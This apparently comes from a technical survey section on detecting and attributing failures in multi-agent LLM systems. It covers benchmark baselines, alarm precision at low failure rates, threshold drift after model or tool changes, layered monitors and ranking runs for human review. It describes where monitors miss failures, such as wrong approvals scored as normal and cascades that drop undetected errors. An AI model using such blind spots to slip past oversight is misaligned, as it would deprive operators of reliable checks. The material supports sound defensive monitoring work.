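Anomaly detection can help narrow the search for where an error began. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) trains an autoencoder on runs with verified good outcomes, selects the steps that the autoencoder reconstructs worst, and passes them to a language model with some of their context. The language model then has less of the log to read, but a wrong approval that looks like a correct one may not be among the selected steps.

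### A rule that always names the last step

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, by Naagarajan and Streif, shows that a rule can score high on attribution without analyzing the run. The rule always names the last step, and it was right in 67%, 88% and 96% of cases on the three sets of SILENT-Bench failures from Llama agents.

The reason is how the benchmark labels omissions. An omission has no decisive action, so the benchmark labels the point where the agent gave up, either the handover to a human or the last tool call, which is nearly always at the end. Replay confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of the 596 failures in the benchmark's main test set. In 38 failures with a confirmed step, the best positional rule scored 44.2%, about the same as random guessing at 42.5%. Guessing does so well because many of these runs are very short. The last-step rule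 also did much worse on two other agents, scoring 15% on Qwen and 41% on Gemma.

Confirmed decisive steps are more common elsewhere. They appeared in 63.3% of GPT-4.1's failures on the retail tasks of tau2-bench and 87.4% on the telecom tasks, but in only 7.6% of a coding agent's failures on SWE-bench Verified. The coding figure rises to 52.4% if the definition counts a failure as unavoidable once the reference repair no longer fits the changed code.

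To separate skill from position, Naagarajan and Streif calculate the positional lift:

L = Acc − A_pos

Lift is Acc − A_pos, where Acc is the method's accuracy and A_pos is the accuracy of whichever rule does best among always naming the first step, always the middle or always the last. Suppose the labelled step comes last in seven of ten failed runs, and a method names the correct step in six. Its accuracy is 60%, but its lift is −10 points. In another ten runs, the labelled steps are more spread out, so the best rule is right in only two, and a method is right in five. Its accuracy is 50%, but its lift is +30 points.

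On the three Llama sets, no method tested had a positive lift. The step with the most unusual internal activations was the labelled one in 12% to 53% of cases, although activations were the study's best signal for detecting failures. A GPT-4o judge also did worse than the last-step rule, partly because it looked for an early cause. When the researchers told another judge, Mistral-24B, that the give-up point counts as the decisive step of an omission, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set and from 5% to 31% on another. Much of its apparent error therefore came from placing the start of an omission at a different step than the labels did.

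### Systems that beat the rule

With the same correction, several published systems beat the rule on Who&When, meaning that the 95% interval for each system's lift lies above zero. They include RAFFLES, CHIEF, CORRECT and the 8-billion-parameter model from *AgenTracer*, which was trained on failures located by replay and on deliberately injected faults.

| System | Runs | Step accuracy | Lift in points | Beats the rule |
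|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES | Algorithm-generated | 51.6% | +35.7 | Yes |
| AgenTracer, given the correct answer | Algorithm-generated | 42.9% | +27.0 | Yes |
| CORRECT | Algorithm-generated | 38.1% | +22.2 | Yes |
| AgenTracer, without the answer | Algorithm-generated | 37.3% | +21.4 | Yes |
| Best original Who&When result | Algorithm-generated | 25.4% | +9.5 | No |
| CHIEF | Hand-crafted | 29.3% | +17.2 | Yes |
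| RAFFLES | Hand-crafted | 27.6% | +15.5 | Yes |
| AgenTracer | Hand-crafted | 20.7% | +8.6 | No |
| CORRECT | Hand-crafted | 17.2% | +5.1 | No |
| Best original Who&When result | Hand-crafted | 8.6% | −3.4 | No |

These systems do get some information from the runs, but how much they improve on a baseline rule depends on the rule. Always naming the second step scores 26.0% on the algorithm-generated runs, slightly above the benchmark's best original result but far below RAFFLES.

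### Runs with several errors

Labelling only one error per run also leaves out any others. TRAIL is a collection of 143 agent runs in which people marked every error they found. Naagarajan and Streif counted more than one error in 81.1% of the runs and an average of about four per run. They asked a GPT-4o judge to identify the decisive step, and it never chose the labelled one, though it came within two steps in 18% of the runs. Some of its answers may have pointed to other real errors.

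Newer judges also disagree with each other. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), three models from different families examined 47 failed runs and 10 successful ones, and all three chose the same step in only 3 of the 57. The study also continued runs from different points to measure whether the chance of success dropped at the chosen step. It did not drop for 9 of 12 steps chosen by a model and 5 of 10 chosen by a person. These samples are small, but they suggest that a step can look like the cause to a careful reader without having lowered the chance of success.

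### LumiMAS's root-cause agent

After LumiMAS's classifier assigns a failure type to an alarm, a root-cause agent reads the log in order, names the first agent that introduced the problem and explains how the problem spread. Solomon and colleagues found that the root-cause agent did better on attacks than their GPT-4o judges, which assess each agent's work separately, but slightly worse on hallucination and bias.

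A likely reason is that the effects of an attack spread from one agent to the next, so the whole log helps trace them, whereas a biased answer can often be recognised from one agent's output. The root-cause agent also relies on the suggested failure type, and the classifier often mistook attacks for hallucinations.

None of the tests measured how well the root-cause agent locates a missed check. If HalluCheck's first agent invents an answer and the verifier accepts it, both have failed, but the root-cause agent is instructed to identify only the first one to fail.

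### Using attribution after a missed check

Attribution can help an operator decide which part of a failed run to read first. On Who&When's hand-crafted systems, even the most accurate method picks the wrong step about seven times in ten, so a person should confirm the cause before anyone changes the system. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that software rank the likely steps and a person sign off on the attribution. It also warns that combining several automated readers does not by itself make the result reliable.

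Attribution cannot replace failure detection. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, the GPT-6 judges named a mistake in 8 of the 10 successful runs. Of the 47 failed runs, GPT-5.5 found no mistake in 11 and o3 found none in 13.

After a missed check, the operator also has to find out why the later agents let the error through. In the invoice example, a correct attribution identifies the wrong sum of 715 as the origin of the error. If the verifier had all three invoice amounts, its check was faulty. If it received only the total, it couldn't check the sum, and the handover needs fixing. A method can score high on attribution without being able to tell these cases apart, because the benchmark labels usually mark only where the error began.

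The name of the failure mode does not show where the error began either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* linked each frequent MAST mode, including incorrect verification, to between 4 and 11 combinations of where the error arose in the agent's work and what kind of information it affected. For an omission, the most useful finding is often which action is missing, and a monitor can find that by checking a list of required calls, without identifying a decisive step.

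## How reliable are the alarms in a running system?

Operators can act on alarms only if enough of them point to real failures. The share that do, called precision, falls as failures become rarer, and most published tests contain far more failures than a well-run system would. A threshold that worked in testing can also stop working when a developer changes the model or adds a tool.

### Base rates

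Let π be the share of runs that fail, R the monitor's recall and F its false positive rate. Then

precision = Rπ / [Rπ + F(1 − π)]

In the tests by Solomon and colleagues, LumiMAS's combined detector had an average recall of 0.768 and an average false positive rate of 0.267. If 5% of runs fail,

precision = (0.768 × 0.05) / (0.768 × 0.05 + 0.267 × 0.95) ≈ 0.13

If 50 of 1,000 runs failed, the detector would flag 38 of the failures and 254 good runs, so about 13% of its alarms would be correct. In LumiMAS's test sets, where half of the runs contained a failure, about three quarters of the alarms were correct. The 13% figure is only an illustration, because the detector could flag different shares of failures and good runs in a system that rarely fails.

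Writing the formula in terms of odds makes it easier to compare monitors:

precision / (1 − precision) = (R / F) × π / (1 − π)

An alarm multiplies the odds that a run has failed by R/F. If 5% of runs fail, the odds before an alarm are 1 to 19, so R/F must reach 19 for half of the alarms to be correct. If 1% fail, R/F must reach 99.

| Monitor | Recall | False positive rate | R/F | Precision if 5% fail | Precision if 1% fail |
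|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LumiMAS, combined detector | 0.768 | 0.267 | 2.9 | 13% | 3% |
| Dubey's monitor, low temperature | 0.54 | 0.175 | 3.1 | 14% | 3% |
| Dubey's Gemini judge | 0.548 | 0.052 | 10.5 | 36% | 10% |
| SILENT-Bench detector, looser threshold | 0.632 | 0.10 | 6.3 | 25% | 6% |
| SILENT-Bench detector, stricter threshold | 0.576 | 0.05 | 11.5 | 38% | 10% |

The SILENT-Bench figures come from *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, in which Naagarajan and Streif tested a detector that adds up the scores for activations, text and tool errors. At the looser threshold, 98% of its alarms on the benchmark's own runs were correct, because 144 of the 165 runs had failed.

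Even the lower figures are uncertain because only 21 runs in that set succeeded. The published precision implies that the looser threshold flagged two of them and the stricter one flagged one. The actual false positive rate at the looser threshold could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 30%. At 30%, precision in a system where 5% of runs fail would be 10% instead of 25%.

Dubey's deterministic checks flagged none of 64 good runs in the later test, but checks that wrongly flag 4.6% of good runs would still have about a 5% chance of producing that result. At that false positive rate, with a recall of 93% and 5% of runs failing, only about half of the alarms would be correct.

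Failure rates vary widely between systems. Cemri and colleagues reported a 41% failure rate for the best of their systems. At that rate, two thirds of LumiMAS's alarms would be correct, but reading runs at random would also find many failures. In Advani's tau2-bench data, which came from newer models, only about 6% of runs were false successes. As agents improve and fail less often, an unchanged monitor becomes less precise. To measure their own failure rate, operators have to check a random sample of runs, since silent failures do not appear in the error log.

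### Choosing a threshold

LumiMAS sets its threshold to maximise F1 on a validation set in which half of the runs contain a failure. The best threshold depends on the proportion of runs that contain a failure, as two hypothetical settings of one detector show.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| False positive rate | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| F1 if half of the runs fail | 0.75 | 0.65 |
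| F1 if 5% of the runs fail | 0.22 | 0.41 |

A does better on a balanced validation set, but B would do better in a system with few failures. Flagging every run gives an F1 of 0.667 on a balanced set, which can be enough to make it the best-scoring option. When the researchers fed misinformation to the LangGraph story writer, LogBERT's threshold flagged every run in the test set, including the good ones. Solomon and colleagues advise users to adjust the threshold based on how they weigh missed failures against false alarms.

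Dubey, and also Naagarajan and Streif, instead set the threshold so that a chosen share of healthy runs, such as 5% or 10%, scores above it. This requires no examples of failure and sets the false positive rate directly. However, it doesn't measure recall, so the developer still needs some failed runs to find out whether the monitor catches any failures.

Estimating a threshold also takes more runs than estimating an average. In SILENT-Bench, ranking runs by their activations worked well with as few as five trusted runs, but five scores are too few to estimate the level that 5% of healthy runs would exceed. Even with 20 scores, that estimate depends largely on the single highest one.

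A monitor can also exceed its false-alarm budget on new runs. Dubey usually sets the budget at 5%. The monitor flagged 4.4% of healthy runs on simulated data, but 17% in the comparison with deterministic checks. Run length may be one reason, because the monitor uses the highest score a run reaches, and a longer healthy run has more chances to cross the threshold.

### Moving a monitor to another model or system

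Dubey tested whether a monitor fitted to one model works on another. The task, tools and injected failures stayed the same, but the agent changed from Qwen2.5 7B to Llama 3.1 8B. AUROC was 0.527, close to chance, and the monitor flagged 75% of the healthy runs. After Dubey refitted it on healthy Llama runs, AUROC rose to 0.885. The failures were therefore detectable, but the monitor's original baseline for normal behaviour did not fit Llama.

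Moving the monitor from the 7B Qwen model to the 3B version also reduced its performance to chance. This case is less clear because refitting raised AUROC only to 0.556, so the smaller model's failures may just be hard to detect.

The evidence from SILENT-Bench on whether a reference works across domains is mixed. On the larger set of 660 runs, AUROC stayed close to its original level when Naagarajan and Streif took the reference from the other domain. They attribute an earlier collapse in AUROC to the very small number of successful retail runs. They still advise calibrating each deployment separately. A reference can rank runs well in a new domain even if the old threshold no longer fits.

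AUROC can therefore mislead readers about how a monitor will perform at a strict threshold. Suppose every failed run scores higher than 75% of the good runs but lower than the other 25%. AUROC is 0.75, yet a threshold that flags 5% of good runs catches no failures.

Similarly, Dubey's monitor caught only 4.8% of the failures on AFTraj-2K with false positives limited to 5%, despite an AUROC of 0.745. It caught 31% of the unsafe runs on ATBench, where its AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.779. A developer comparing monitors should therefore look at recall at the false positive rate they can tolerate.

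### Changes after deployment

A running system also changes over time. Solomon and colleagues made two changes to their travel planner without retraining the detector. They reworded one agent's description while keeping its meaning and, separately, gave the agents a new tool for checking the weather. The last column below applies the precision formula to their results.

| Version | Recall | False positive rate | Precision if 5% fail |
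|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.950 | 0.250 | 17% |
| Reworded description | 0.900 | 0.270 | 15% |
| New weather tool | 1.000 | 0.890 | 6% |

The new wording made little difference, but the new tool made the alarms almost useless because the detector then flagged nearly everything. That is the only reason recall reached 100%. A developer who replays only known failures after an update would see perfect recall, so the test also needs known good runs.

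In production, such a change would raise the share of runs that trigger an alarm from about 29% to 90%. The share could rise just as much if the weather tool broke and most runs really failed. Reading a few of the flagged runs would usually show which had happened.

Retraining LumiMAS takes little computing time, but it requires new benign runs that use the weather tool. Until there are enough of these runs, the operator has to rely on other checks. Solomon and colleagues conclude that changes such as new tools require retraining, while small wording changes usually do not. This is a rough guide, because they tested only one example of each on one application.

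Changing the agent's settings can have a smaller effect. When Naagarajan and Streif raised the sampling temperature of their airline agent to 0.7, the activation detector's AUROC fell from 0.818 to 0.793 with the old reference, but recovered to 0.814 with a new one. They didn't report how the false positive rate changed, which matters more than AUROC to an operator who uses a fixed threshold.

Drift can also come from users. Changing the model that played the customer in SILENT-Bench lowered the text detector's AUROC from 0.805 to 0.547, while the activation detector's rose from 0.781 to 0.810. A text monitor may therefore need a new reference when a service opens to a different group of customers, even if the code has not changed.

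*MAESTRO* ran 12 multi-agent systems repeatedly and found that which agents interacted stayed stable, while the order and timing of calls varied from run to run. An unusual connection between agents is therefore more informative than an unusual duration, and a threshold on duration must allow for wide normal variation. The system's architecture had the largest influence on resource use, often larger than that of the underlying model, so a developer who reorganises the agents should expect to set new limits on time and tokens. Dubey leaves clock time out of the released monitor because it depends on the machine.

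### How closely the tests resemble real use

Most of the tests inject failures because natural ones are hard to collect in sufficient numbers. Dubey planned a study of invented figures and decided in advance that it needed at least 10 cases, but the 55 runs produced only two, and Dubey made no claim about detection from them. All 175 runs without injected faults contained nine cases, and even at that higher rate, a test with 10 cases would need almost 200 runs. Injection avoids the shortage, but good results on injected failures may not carry over to natural ones, which the same monitor ranked poorly.

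The systems tested are also small. LumiMAS's seven applications have three to five agents each, and the experiment with ten agents measured only the detector's speed. SILENT-Bench has one agent per run. These results don't show how many false alarms to expect in a deployment with dozens of agents, where even healthy runs can take many different paths.

The models tested are mostly old or small, including GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Llama succeeded in fewer than one in ten SILENT-Bench runs, too low a rate for an agent that serves customers. Newer agents probably fail less often, which lowers precision, and leave fewer visible signs when they do, which may lower recall.

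*MAESTRO* reports results from a survey of practitioners in which about 75% of teams evaluated their agent systems in production without formal benchmarks, relying on A/B tests and feedback from experts and users. These teams may lack the labelled runs needed to measure recall or choose a threshold by F1.

In almost half of the applications, agents took fewer than five steps before a person checked the work. Dubey's monitor does best when a run continues for at least nine steps after the error, so it would have little time to raise an alarm in these applications. But 66% of respondents accepted response times of more than a minute, which leaves time for an LLM judge to read the result before the user sees it.

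The survey also found that practitioners prefer fixed workflows, which make structural monitoring easier because every run should contain the same steps. But in 85% of the cases from the accompanying interviews, developers had built their agents without a third-party framework. Those developers would have to record the events themselves that LumiMAS collects from CrewAI and LangGraph. In their survey of agent operations, Wang and colleagues describe current practice as fragmented and mostly limited to analysis after the fact.

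### Combining monitors by cost

Deterministic checks and anomaly detectors cost almost nothing per run, LLM judges cost more, and human reviewers cost the most. The checks and detectors can therefore be used on every run, and LLM judges and human reviewers only where they are likely to find something.

LumiMAS has an optional second stage in which a language model can cancel the detector's alarms. On CrewAI, this stage lowered the combined detector's average false positive rate across the seven scenarios from 0.279 to 0.100, and its average recall from 0.763 to 0.676. The table applies these averages to 1,000 runs, 50 of which are failures.

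| Runs that people read | Number of runs | Failures among them | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Runs flagged by the detector | 303 | 38 | 13% |
| Runs still flagged after the second stage | 129 | 34 | 26% |

If each review takes ten minutes, people spend about 21 hours instead of 50 but miss four of the 38 failures the detector flagged. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm those four failures do. The second stage could miss many more failures when work is unfinished or badly checked, because it has no label for those problems.

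In a sequence like this, later stages cannot recover failures that earlier ones missed. The judge never receives the 12 failures that the detector missed, even if it would have identified them. In simulated runs, Dubey's layered system used about 6% of the calls needed to judge every step, but it recovered only 43% of the detections.

Verification failures make this weakness worse because the first monitor often scores them as normal. An operator can catch more of them by applying deterministic checks to every run and sending any violation to repair or review, whatever the run's anomaly score. Sending some unflagged runs to the judge also helps, especially runs where a mistake would be serious.

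A simple rule shows which runs deserve a closer look. Let p be the probability that a run has failed, L the loss that a review would prevent if it has, and c the cost of the review. The review is worthwhile if

p × L > c

Suppose a review costs $5. With LumiMAS's average rates, if 5% of runs fail, a flagged run has a 13% chance of having failed, so reviewing it is worthwhile if an undetected failure costs more than about $38. An unflagged run still has a 1.6% chance of having failed, so reviewing it is worthwhile if the loss would exceed roughly $305. A payment of several thousand dollars would therefore justify a review even without an alarm, while a flagged Instagram post might not. This assumes that the reviewer recognises the failure and can still prevent the loss.

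### Ranking runs for review

Because most alarms would be false at realistic failure rates, Naagarajan and Streif recommend using their monitor to rank runs for human reviewers, not to replace the reviewers. They also suggest setting the threshold according to how many alarms a team can handle. For example, a team with time to read 50 of the day's 1,000 runs would read the 50 with the highest scores.

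Ranking runs by anomaly score is less sensitive to drift than flagging runs above a fixed threshold. If a software update raises every score by the same amount, a fixed threshold may flag most runs, but the ranking does not change. Scores are harder to compare across applications, so each application needs its own ranking. Otherwise, an application with naturally long runs could fill the top places in a shared list.

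Ranking does not help if the failures are further down the list. In AFTraj-2K, 771 of 1,882 runs (41%) failed. If Dubey's monitor had flagged 5% of the good runs there, its intended budget, it would have flagged about 56 good runs and 37 failed ones. About 40% of the flagged runs would have been failures, so reading the top of the list would have been no better than picking runs at random.

Reviewers therefore also need a random sample of low-ranked runs to estimate how many failures the monitor misses and check whether a new kind of failure has appeared. The sample has to be fairly large. In the example with LumiMAS's second stage, 16 failures remain among 871 unflagged runs, so a random sample of 100 would contain about two.

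The reviewed runs can also serve as training data. Advani's classifier improved on a new domain with 50 to 100 labelled examples of each outcome. If 26% of flagged runs are real failures, a team would find 50 failures after reviewing about 190 flagged runs, compared with 1,000 runs chosen at random. But a classifier trained only on flagged failures would mostly learn the kinds that the monitor already catches, so the training data should also include the random sample.

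Naagarajan and Streif also warn that a lightweight detector could make failures easy to hide, because an operator could quietly drop the flagged runs from the records. They recommend keeping all alarms in the audit trail so that others can see when someone filters or removes them.
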